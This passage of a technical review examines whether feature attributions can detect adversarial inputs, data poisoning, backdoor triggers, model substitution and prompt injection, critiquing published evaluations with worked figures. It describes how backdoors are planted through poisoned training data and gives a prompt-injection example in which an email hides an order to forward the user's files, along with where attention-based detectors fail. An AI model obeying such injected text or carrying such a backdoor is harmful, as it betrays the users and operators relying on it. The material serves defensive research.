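|---|---|---|
| FGSM attacks detected | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| PGD attacks detected | 100% | 92.1% |
| DeepFool attacks detected | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| False positives | 0.45% | 2.65% |

The attributions changed a great deal under attack. The time between packets ranked 33rd of the 39 features in unaltered traffic and 4th under PGD. (The paper gives identical SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool on every feature, which is probably a copying error.)

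It's unclear how much of the detector's success is due to attributions. The paper says in one place that the comparison detector was trained on FGSM attacks and in another that it was trained only on unaltered data. A better comparison would be the same autoencoder trained on the traffic features themselves. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), detectors that use reconstruction errors and consistency checks, apparently without feature attributions, scored at least 0.99 on every measure. However, they were tested on different data and a different attack.

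The 0.45% false positive rate is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues define the autoencoder's training data as the attributions of malicious traffic. If the 10,000 unaltered test cases were malicious too, the rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag harmless traffic.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested intrusion detection, on a different data set. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for five attacks, while the simplified ML-LOO's was between 0.63 and 0.76. Both studies altered the recorded features directly instead of sending altered traffic over a network. Bhusal and colleagues warn that real traffic might not be able to produce such inputs, in which case the results may not apply to the attacks an operator would face.

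These results may not carry over to payment fraud, which has different features and allows different changes. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of several uses including fraud detection, finds that researchers have done little testing of defences against attacks on tabular models. One defence it describes relies on rules that genuine data always satisfy. If a payment's total must equal the sum of its items, a simple check that doesn't use attributions will catch an attacker who changes only the total.

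*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for classifiers that make a separate prediction from each of many random groups of features and then take a vote. Suppose 60 of 100 groups vote "fraud" and 40 vote "legitimate". To reverse the result, an attacker has to change at least 11 votes, and can change only the votes of groups that contain an altered feature. The altered features must therefore matter to the new result. The paper proves that if the attacker alters no more than a set number of features, a certain number of those will be among the top-ranked features. This can help an investigator work out which features an attacker changed, but not whether an attack took place, because ordinary inputs have top-ranked features too.

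### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Still, an input that raises an alarm is 94 times as likely to be an attack as an average input. That may justify asking a customer to confirm a payment, but not blocking the account. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

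Many studies test detectors on equal numbers of ordinary and altered inputs, which makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be if attacks were rare. Sharma and colleagues report that 99.55% of their detector's alarms were correct. With the same error rates but only one attack in 10,000 inputs, about 2% would be correct. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) also uses equal numbers, with a threshold set to flag 2% of ordinary inputs. If such a detector caught 95% of attacks, 98% of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only 0.5% would be correct at one attack in 10,000 inputs.

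Combining alarms from the same source can help. At a 1% false positive rate, the chance that a detector flags three or more of a customer's ten legitimate payments is about 0.01% if the errors are independent. In practice, a customer with unusual but honest habits may trigger repeated false alarms.

### What a sound evaluation must report

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, show that a detection rate can be misleading on its own. They re-tested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition that strengthens the neurons linked to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags an image if the prediction changes. The original test set contained only altered images, so it couldn't measure false positives.

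With the default setting, Ma and Ye detected 19% of one type of attack, compared with the published 97%. They could reproduce the published figures only by choosing a different setting for each attack. In another test, one setting caught all 1,320 images that fooled the model, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that the model still classified correctly. The results also varied with the operating system and software framework, though Ma and Ye tested this on only a few images.

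A sound evaluation should therefore fix the settings in advance and report the detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports the detection rate at 1% false positives and the false positive rate at 95% detection. The test also needs enough ordinary inputs to measure the false positive rate. Yang and colleagues used 1,000, so a 1% rate means ten wrongly flagged images. Even if a detector flags none of 10,000 ordinary inputs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, fewer than half the alarms in the example above would be real.

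Those ordinary inputs should include ones that the model gets wrong, because they may have unusual attributions too. Yang and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues used only images that the model had classified correctly. If a model misclassifies 5% of ordinary inputs and the detector flags 20% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is 1.95%, nearly double the 1% measured when the misclassified inputs are left out. Harmless changes in the data can raise the false positive rate further, as they did for the attribution monitor GAIA-z.

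The evaluation should also cover:

- **Unfamiliar attacks.** *NeuroTrace* warns that a detector trained on a mixture of every tested attack hasn't shown that it can catch new ones. It therefore also trains on attacks that use knowledge of the model's internals and tests on attacks that don't, and the reverse.
- **Simpler detectors.** The same method should run on the raw inputs and on the predictions, to show whether the attributions add anything.
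- **Realistic changes.** For tabular data, the altered inputs should be ones that a real payment or a real stream of network traffic could produce.
- **The expected share of real alarms.** This depends on how common attacks are in service, so the evaluation should give it for several plausible rates.
- **Running costs.** A check on every input requires an explanation for every input, not just for a sample.
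- **Informed attackers.** *Learning to Verify* (2026) tests its detector on attackers who know about it, at a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

A detector tested only on attackers who are unaware of it may fail against informed ones. PASA's AUC, for example, fell from 0.98 to 0.69 against informed attackers. Fidel and colleagues left tests with informed attackers to future work, and Sharma and colleagues report none. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) is more thorough and reports tests of informed attackers, unfamiliar attacks, simpler detectors and running time.

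## Can attributions reveal poisoned data or a tampered model?

An adversarial input leaves the model unchanged. Other attacks change the model itself, so it can make errors on inputs that nobody has altered.

- Data poisoning means corrupting training examples. In label flipping, for instance, an attacker changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. Marking a small fraction of spam as legitimate can significantly weaken a spam filter, according to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).
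- A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output whenever the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain value in one field. On other inputs, the model works as expected. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data.
- Model substitution means secretly running a different model from the approved or advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers of language models who might bill customers for one model and run another.

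### Comparing two models on the same inputs

As with models that keep learning, an operator can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the live data by computing attributions for the same saved inputs, with the same reference rows, on every new version of the model.

Suppose a fraud model returns 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the baseline is zero and every live input is (1, 1). The table shows the attributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ after each of two events.

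| Event | Live data | Saved input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Live values of *x*₁ fall to 1/3 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Retraining on poisoned data changes the model to *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The live attributions are the same after both events, but the saved input's attributions change only if the model does.

Comparing a model's attributions before and after retraining doesn't show why the model changed. If an attacker relabelled many frauds as legitimate, the retrained model would rely less on the features that used to indicate fraud. The same would happen if criminals had abandoned that type of fraud. To tell the two apart, someone has to check a sample of the new training labels. Light poisoning may also go unnoticed, because attributions ordinarily vary between equally accurate retrained models and its effect may be no larger than that variation.

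*Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) compared models trained on clean data about agents in a simulated game with models trained on falsified data. At a poisoning level of 40%, the features' average effects on 100 test samples differed clearly from the clean model's (p = 0.0007). The model's performance had fallen to 63% at that level, so an ordinary test on labelled data would also have revealed the problem.

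An operator who has kept a trusted copy of the data can train a clean model for comparison. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) uses this comparison to check contractors who anonymise data. If a model trained on the anonymised data has different SHAP values from one trained on the original data, the contractor's processing has changed the relations between features and outcomes.

An operator who downloads a ready-made model may have no clean version to compare it with. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a check for models that summarise text, which doesn't use attributions. It measures how much a summary changes when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. Clean models averaged 3.0, and models with 10% poisoned training data scored 8.2 to 8.7.

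### Finding poisoned training examples

Attributions can also help to find the poisoned examples themselves. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, tested this on a neural network that uses 121 features to classify network traffic as benign or malicious. They planted a trigger in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The trigger was a value of 66 in a field that normally ranges from 62 to 64. Their method works as follows:

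1. Run the data through the model and keep the records that it classifies as benign.
2. Calculate each feature's contribution to each prediction by multiplying its value by the model's slope for that feature at that input.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group records with similar contributions.
4. Treat the largest group as normal, and find the features whose average contributions differ most in the other groups.
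5. Ask an expert to inspect the values of those features.

A second experiment used a trigger made of two fields. The method found one suspicious group in each experiment.

| | One-field trigger | Two-field trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious traffic detected without the trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Malicious traffic detected with the trigger | 5.2% | 0% |
| Grouped records with the trigger that were in the suspicious group | 3,233 of 3,236 | 3,143 of 3,573 |
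| Ordinary records in the suspicious group | 0 | 0 |

Høyheim and colleagues then removed the network connections that the trigger used. Afterwards the model detected 90.9% and 90.5% of malicious traffic that contained the trigger, and its accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed.

These results are promising, but the test was easy. A simple range check would have found the value 66, and the trigger appeared in about 8% of the grouped records, far more than the 1% in the whole data set. Høyheim and colleagues report no test on an unpoisoned model, so we don't know how often clean data would produce a suspicious group. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong correlation or overfitting, so it needs an expert.

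### Checking participants in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phones train copies of a model on their private data and send the copies to a server, which averages them. A malicious participant can poison the shared model, and the server can't inspect anyone's training data. But the server can compute attributions for the same inputs on every participant's model, unless the system encrypts the models so that the server can read only their total.

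Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues (2025), in *SHERPA*, developed a defence based on this comparison:

1. Choose a few inputs and compute SHAP values for every participant's model and every class.
2. Cluster the results. Honest models should have similar attributions for the same class, so each cluster should contain only one class.
3. If a cluster contains several classes, raise the suspicion score of every participant in it.
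4. Exclude participants whose score is above average, and give the others less weight the higher their scores.

The test had 20 participants, ten of whom had trained on random labels. Two of the four data sets, MNIST and Fashion, contain images, and the other two contain tables of network traffic.

| Data | Poisoners detected | Honest participants wrongly flagged | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with defence |
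|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 0% | 87.5% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
| Fashion | 92% | 6% | 71.4% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| NSL-KDD | 98% | 24.4% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 5G-NIDD | 86% | 16.4% | 99.4% | 92.6% | 98.9% |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy but wrongly flagged many honest participants on the tabular data. Excluding honest participants would do more harm if participants had different kinds of data, for example if only one hospital treated a rare disease.

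When there are only two classes, the method works better with more inputs. On photographs of faces, using five inputs instead of one raised the share of poisoners detected from 60% to 100% and reduced the share of honest participants wrongly flagged from 46% to 9%.

Random labels are a crude attack, however. A model trained on them would classify only about one digit in ten correctly, so the server could detect the attack by measuring accuracy on a few labelled images. Sandeepa and colleagues compared their method with three other defences, but not with this check.

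The scoring rule may also work less well against subtler attacks. Participants with random labels form a cluster of their own, so only their scores rise. If they had swapped only the labels 1 and 7, their attributions would share clusters with honest participants' attributions, and the rule would raise everyone's score equally. Because the rule excludes anyone with an above-average score, it will exclude at least one participant whenever the scores differ, even if nobody is malicious.

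Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, compare each participant's feature importances φ*i* with a reference φref:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert \phi_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If the reference is (3, 1) and a participant's importances are (1, 1), the score is 1 − 2/3.16 = 0.37. The server excludes participants whose score is more than two standard deviations below the mean.

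Honest participants had an average score of 0.89 and poisoners 0.42. But this cut-off works only if the server knows the mean and standard deviation for honest participants. Suppose 30% of participants are poisoners and everyone has their group's average score. The mean over all participants is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the cut-off is about 0.32 and every poisoner passes.

When 30% of participants flipped labels, the shared model was 93.2% accurate, compared with 67.8% under plain averaging and 90.1% under FLAME, the best of the other defences. Attributions may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also gives more weight to participants with accurate models.

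Singh and colleagues also report that the method wrongly excluded 8.2% of honest participants when each participant had data from only one class. It also missed slow poisoning, which reduced accuracy by 7.3% over 50 rounds. Comparison with a fixed early reference would be more likely to reveal the accumulated change, as with slow changes in live data.

(*FedSV* (2025) also uses Shapley values to find malicious participants, but it divides credit among the participants instead of the features.)

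### Locating a trigger

If an input contains a trigger, attributions can help locate it. Suppose a backdoor makes the model 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ return 0 whenever a third feature, *x*₃, equals 66 instead of its usual 64. The baseline is (0, 0, 64).

| Input | Model | Prediction | Attributions of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 64) | Clean | 4 | 3, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 64) | Backdoored | 4 | 3, 1, 0 |
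| (1, 1, 66) | Clean | 4 | 3, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 66) | Backdoored | 0 | 1.5, 0.5, −2 |

When the trigger is present, *x*₃ goes from having no influence to having the largest attribution.

In an image, the trigger may be a small region with an outsized influence. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) gradually masks more of an image and tracks the model's internal representation of it. While the trigger is active, masking other parts changes the representation little, because the model's attention is concentrated on the trigger. Once the masks cover almost half of the trigger, it stops working, attention returns to the rest of the image, and the representation changes sharply.

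A search for small patches can miss larger triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions without assuming what the trigger looks like or where it is.

Detecting a trigger and locating it are separate problems. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual internal activity in models that process images and text. On one model, it detected 92.4% of inputs with an active backdoor, at a false positive rate of 9.93%, so most of its alarms would be false if triggers were rare. On another model, attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases.

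### When no checked input contains the trigger

In the first two rows of the last table, the clean and backdoored models have identical attributions. If the models differ only when the trigger is present, and none of the combinations of input and reference values used to compute the attributions contains it, the attributions must be the same, so checking more clean inputs would not help.

A sample of live data may contain the trigger, but only if the attacker is already using it and the sample is large enough. If one payment in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 payments has a 90% chance of missing it. An operator would need to sample about 30,000 payments for a 95% chance of including it.

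Learning a backdoor may also slightly change how a model handles ordinary inputs. The best evidence on whether attributions reveal such changes comes from research on spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. Adding the signal to an image from another class then made these models predict the class trained with the signal more than 85% of the time, much as a backdoor trigger would.

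They computed attributions with four methods based on the model's gradients and measured how similar the resulting maps were, where 1 means identical. For the model that estimates bone age from X-rays of hands, the results with the hospital tag were:

- When the tag was present, the defective model's attributions had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore confirm that the model relied on it.
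- When the tag was absent, the similarity between the defective and normal models' attributions was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps differed, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they did not reveal the problem.
- Normal models' attributions on tagged images had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the map of the tag alone. An engineer could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag.

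None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background, even when the blur was present.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a defective model was 3 with attributions and 4 with no explanation, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about spurious signals. Attributions made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The study covered only images and did not test SHAP, so the results may differ for tabular data.

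Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that attributions can contain evidence that people don't notice. For each of three spurious signals, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to identify the defective models from their attributions and tested it on models it had not seen. Its accuracy was 72% to 83% on the first data set and 99% to 100% on the second, where chance is 50%. On images from unaffected classes that did not contain the signal, its accuracy was still 59% to 69% on the first and 98% to 100% on the second.

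So a defective model can have recognisable attributions even on clean inputs. But the classifier had trained on many models with the same defect, so its builders already knew what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues' results don't show that it could recognise a defect it hadn't trained on.

### Protecting the explanation itself

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, warn that dishonest parties can manipulate SHAP explanations and that auditors should treat them with scepticism. An auditor should therefore compute the attributions independently instead of relying on a report from the model's supplier:

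1. Get access to the deployed model and calculate its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Compare it with a separately stored hash of the approved model. As *PublicCheck* (2022) points out, a dishonest verification service could supply the hash of a compromised model.
2. Choose the inputs and reference rows, and store them where the supplier can't change them. Add any live cases that look suspicious, because they may contain a trigger.
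3. Compute the attributions with settings that someone else can reproduce. *VeriX-Anon* uses TreeSHAP for this reason. With KernelSHAP, the auditor would also need to save the random seed.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was approved. If the model was poisoned before then, the hash will still match.

Customers who can't inspect the model file can test the model's outputs. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) designed inputs for which the model's output changes noticeably after even small changes to its parameters. Fewer than ten queries with these inputs detected tampering more than 99% of the time. Computing attributions takes many more queries, so it makes more sense for investigating how a model has changed than for detecting a change.

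Substitution is harder to detect if a provider uses the other model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests language models by measuring how likely their answers would be under the advertised model. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected it with 200 queries in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the test. Attributions would be unreliable here because each one combines many outputs. If an explanation took 300 queries, about 30 answers would come from the substitute at the same rate, and the explanation would not accurately describe either model.

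## Does the method work for image and language models?

Attribution monitors usually work on tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. An operator can average the attribution of income over 10,000 applicants because every value refers to income. But pixel 400 may show a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next, and the tenth word of a message could be anything. Averaging by position therefore mixes unrelated attributions.

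A monitor that averages attributions by word position can raise false alarms and miss failures. Suppose a model rates two-word film reviews, half of which are "dreadful film" and half "film dreadful". The model gives "dreadful" an attribution of −1 and "film" an attribution of 0, so the average in each position is −0.5. If everyone starts writing "dreadful film", the averages become −1 and 0, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the model treats both words as before. If a faulty update instead makes the model give "film" −1 and "dreadful" 0, both averages stay at −0.5, and the monitor misses that the model now rates every review containing "film" as negative.

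Mougan Navarro tested attribution shift on tables only, and leaves open whether it is useful for images and text.

### Substitutes for fixed positions

One option is to measure how concentrated the attributions are, wherever they fall. Decker and colleagues use entropy for this. If *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total absolute attribution, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one pixel has all the attribution and 2 if four pixels share it equally. It tends to rise with the length of a text, since equal attributions give 3.3 for ten words and 6.6 for 100. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm just because customers had started writing longer messages. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of words corrects this. But entropy can't show what the model relies on, and in the film example it is 0 whether the model reacts only to "dreadful" or only to "film".

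Another option is to group inputs by meaning, as Szandala and Raczkowski did when they grouped a graph's edges by structural role. *llmSHAP* (2025) divides a medical prompt into symptoms, queries a language model with different sets of them, and uses the Shapley rule to divide the attribution for the answer among the symptoms. "Fever" means the same in every prompt, so an operator could average its attribution over patients as if it were a column in a table, but most text doesn't divide so neatly. For images, *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) sorts attributions inside a network into six concepts shared by up to 60 images. A monitor would have to fix these concepts on the reference data, because recalculating them for each batch could change what each concept means.

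Components inside a network can also keep their meaning when an object moves around the picture. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studies CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space so that it can match them. The paper splits an image's representation into contributions from pairs of internal components. These contributions add up to the whole representation, much as Shapley values add up to a prediction. For a word such as "yellow", the paper selects the five pairs that match it best and measures their contribution relative to the whole representation.

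On photographs of cars from different model years, the contributions had an average correlation of 0.85 with whether a car was yellow and 0.71 with whether it was a convertible. From year to year, they roughly followed the true share of such cars. This comes close to tracking internal attributions over time, but Bu and Gandelsman did not measure whether CLIP's accuracy changed. An operator who wanted to know how many cars were yellow could also use CLIP to classify each photograph by colour.

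### Image models

In *Detecting Covariate Drift with Explanations*, Castle, Schwarzenberg and Pourvali applied a two-sample test to whole attribution maps, which they calculated by multiplying each input value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that value. They slightly moved, rotated and resized handwritten digits, and in other tests used adversarial digits and film reviews. Testing the attribution maps generally revealed the change with about a tenth as many examples as testing the raw inputs, compressed inputs or predictions.

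The digits were a favourable case because they are centred and upright in the original data, so each pixel has a fairly consistent meaning. Castle and colleagues also altered every test example, and did not measure the loss of accuracy or report a false alarm rate on unaltered data.

Other researchers compare attribution maps by their overlap, which is the area both maps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses overlap and several other measures to judge whether a medical-image model suits a new dataset. In a student project at Stanford, Gomezjurado (2025) reported that overlap fell below 0.20 before accuracy collapsed. Such a drop could serve as an early warning, but one student report is weak evidence that it would occur with other models and other kinds of change.

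Overlap can fall even when the model recognises an object as well as before. Suppose the model relies on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which moves with the object seven pixels to the right. The old and new patches share 30 pixels and cover 170 between them, so their overlap is 0.18.

The map may also change because the model's answer has changed, so the attributions now explain a different class. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) criticises earlier measures of stability for not distinguishing fragile explanations from a sensitive model, and compares maps only when the prediction has stayed the same. A test of early warning should do the same, since the map has to change before the answer does to give any warning.

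The strongest image results concern single images. *GAIA* (2023) introduced the detector whose variant GAIA-z did poorly on tabular data in Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues' comparison. The detector calculates how sensitive the model's output is to each unit in the network's internal layers. Many of these sensitivities are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are for unfamiliar ones. If 4 of 16 units in one part of the network have non-zero values for a familiar image and 12 do for a new one, the density of non-zero values rises from 0.25 to 0.75, regardless of where those units are in the image.

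*GAIA* reports average false positive rates 23% lower than those of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 45% lower on CIFAR-100, with thresholds set for a true positive rate of 95%. But the unfamiliar images in these tests belonged to classes the model had never learned, so it was bound to misclassify them all. A deployed monitor would also have to ignore harmless changes, such as new lighting.

Hospitals that monitor image models tend to use signals other than attributions. The earlier clinical monitors that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes compare predictions, scan metadata and compressed representations of the images. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* says that all previous attribution monitoring used tabular data. Castle and colleagues' work is an exception, but it compares fixed batches. Apart from Gomezjurado's project, no published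 study appears to track an image model's attributions over time and test whether they change before its accuracy falls.

### Text classifiers during training

A fixed set of texts avoids the problem of positions, because the tenth word of a given text is always the same. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) used a fixed set of 500 texts to track small language models as they learned to classify text. After each of five epochs (passes through the training data), Dhayalkar converted every text's attributions to shares of their total and measured how much the ranking of words had changed since the previous epoch.

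Dhayalkar reports that the attributions stabilised at epoch 3 in every run, but the definition of stabilisation makes this almost inevitable. Five epochs give four changes, *D*₂ to *D*₅. The stabilisation epoch is the earliest at which the average of two consecutive changes is no higher than the median of all four. If the changes shrink steadily, the median is (*D*₃ + *D*₄)/2, so the stabilisation epoch is 3 for any model.

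In a more informative experiment, Dhayalkar gave 80% of the training texts a marker word that revealed the correct label. The marker's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3. Accuracy on texts without the marker was then 84% to 90%, about two to five points lower than for models trained without it. An engineer who saw only the accuracy might not have suspected a problem, although Dhayalkar had the advantage of knowing which word to measure.

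These are real time series, but they cover training. Like any check on saved inputs, the method can compare versions of a model but can't detect a shift in what users write.

### Attribution graphs and reasoning errors

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether attributions inside a language model can reveal mistakes in its written reasoning. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, as follows:

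1. Replace certain parts of the network with transcoders, substitutes trained to produce nearly the same output using a small number of active features that people can often interpret.
2. After each reasoning step, trace how the words and active features influenced one another and the model's output. The result is an attribution graph, in which each edge has a weight for the strength of an influence.
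3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong their influence is and how densely they are connected.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, using steps already labelled right or wrong.

The graph traces influences through the model's internal features, whereas SHAP gives each input one number. The classifier uses summaries of the whole graph, so words don't have to stay in the same position. Training it requires labelled errors.

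| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUC, attribution graphs | AUC, best other method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Maths word problems | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, and they outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities or internal states. But they would work poorly as an alarm. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. A detector set to catch 114 of them would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

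The classifier also transferred badly. When trained only on arithmetic, it had an AUC of 0.57 on word problems, below the 0.63 of a method that uses only the model's outputs. Training on all three tasks raised the AUC to 0.71. A monitor would have the same problem if users began asking a new kind of question, which is when an operator would most need the monitor.

Attribution graphs are more convincing as a diagnostic tool. In one case, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Zhao and colleagues found a highly active internal feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off and reran the step, the model reached the correct answer, 147. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also uses attribution graphs to examine individual failures. In one maths problem, the model's wrong choice depended mostly on a marker at the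 start of the text and hardly at all on the reasoning in the prompt.

Both papers examine single outputs. No published study appears to have tracked attribution graphs, or any other attributions, over time in a deployed language model and compared them with later changes in its accuracy.

### Detecting prompt injection

Language models that read emails or web pages face an attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text. A user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a hidden order to forward the user's files. *Attention Tracker* (2024) detects such attacks from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. When an injection succeeds, attention moves from the user's instruction to the injected text.

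Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe the calculation. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights. If *A*(*I*) is the attention that a head gives to the instruction and *A*(*D*) the attention it gives to the data, the head's focus score is

$$FS = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

If a head gives 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, the score is 0.75. If an injected order reverses those numbers, the score falls to 0.25. The detector averages the scores of heads that responded strongly to attacks in a training set, and flags an input when the average is too low. Dividing the text into instruction and data solves the problem of positions because every input has both parts.

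Attention weights measure how much one part of the network draws on a word, while SHAP values measure how much the output would change without that word. Unlike SHAP values, attention weights don't add up to the prediction.

Kawasaki and Lee tested the detector on five language models. They also tested their own version, AttnDA, which weights each head by how well it separates attacks from ordinary inputs. The table shows the average AUC after training on artificial examples and after training on examples from the same data set.

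| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial examples | Attention Tracker, same data set | AttnDA, artificial examples | AttnDA, same data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Tool use (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Multi-step agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker worked well on short prompts but was close to chance on AgentDojo, where models act as agents that call tools and read long results. The length of those results is one likely reason. Suppose each word of a 20-word instruction gets five times as much attention as each word of the data. The focus score then falls from 0.5 with 100 words of data to 0.09 with 1,000 words, even though there is no attack.

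Attacks also didn't affect all heads in the same way. In one model, 42% of heads gave a larger share of attention to the instruction during AgentDojo attacks, whereas Attention Tracker treats a smaller share as a sign of an attack. AttnDA can use those heads, which helps to explain its AUC of 0.94. But that result comes from a data set of only 51 examples, and AttnDA's AUC on AgentDojo was no higher than 0.65 after training on any of the other data sets.

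Kawasaki and Lee scored each input separately and did not track the focus score over time. An operator who tracked its daily average would probably get an alarm whenever users started submitting longer documents.

### Computing cost

The time an attribution takes depends mainly on how many times the method runs the model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using film reviews. *Tokengeist* (2026) timed others on Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, using conversations. One of these methods, ContextCite, reruns the model 64 times with parts of the conversation removed. *WASD* (2026) gives the average time to calculate an attribution graph. The last column shows how long 10,000 explanations would take if run one after another.

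| Method | Source | Seconds per explanation | Hours for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | *Tokengeist* | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attention | *Faithfulness Evaluation* | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| Slope for each word (saliency) | *Faithfulness Evaluation* | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | *Faithfulness Evaluation* | 6.45 | 18 |
| ContextCite | *Tokengeist* | 9.5 to 25.5 | 26 to 71 |
| Attribution graph | *WASD* | 37.9 | 105 |
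| Value zeroing | *Faithfulness Evaluation* | 45.2 | 126 |

The times come from different hardware and texts, so small differences mean little. But an operator could compute attention scores for every output, while attribution graphs would be practical only for a sample. Zhao and colleagues consider their method to require too much computation for routine checking. They also had to train the transcoders first, on ten billion tokens (words or parts of words) with 32 high-end graphics processors.

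Memory can limit the method even when the calculation is fast. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing the attention weights added only a few milliseconds but raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. The weights form a square table for each head, so doubling the input length would quadruple the extra memory. The detector uses only the last row of each table, and Kawasaki and Lee suggest that storing just that row would reduce memory use.

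Methods based on attention, slopes or attribution graphs also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service usually lack. These customers can still estimate Shapley values by resending the prompt with parts removed, as *llmSHAP* does. For a prompt with ten parts, the most for which *llmSHAP* gives running times, the exact calculation takes 1,024 queries.
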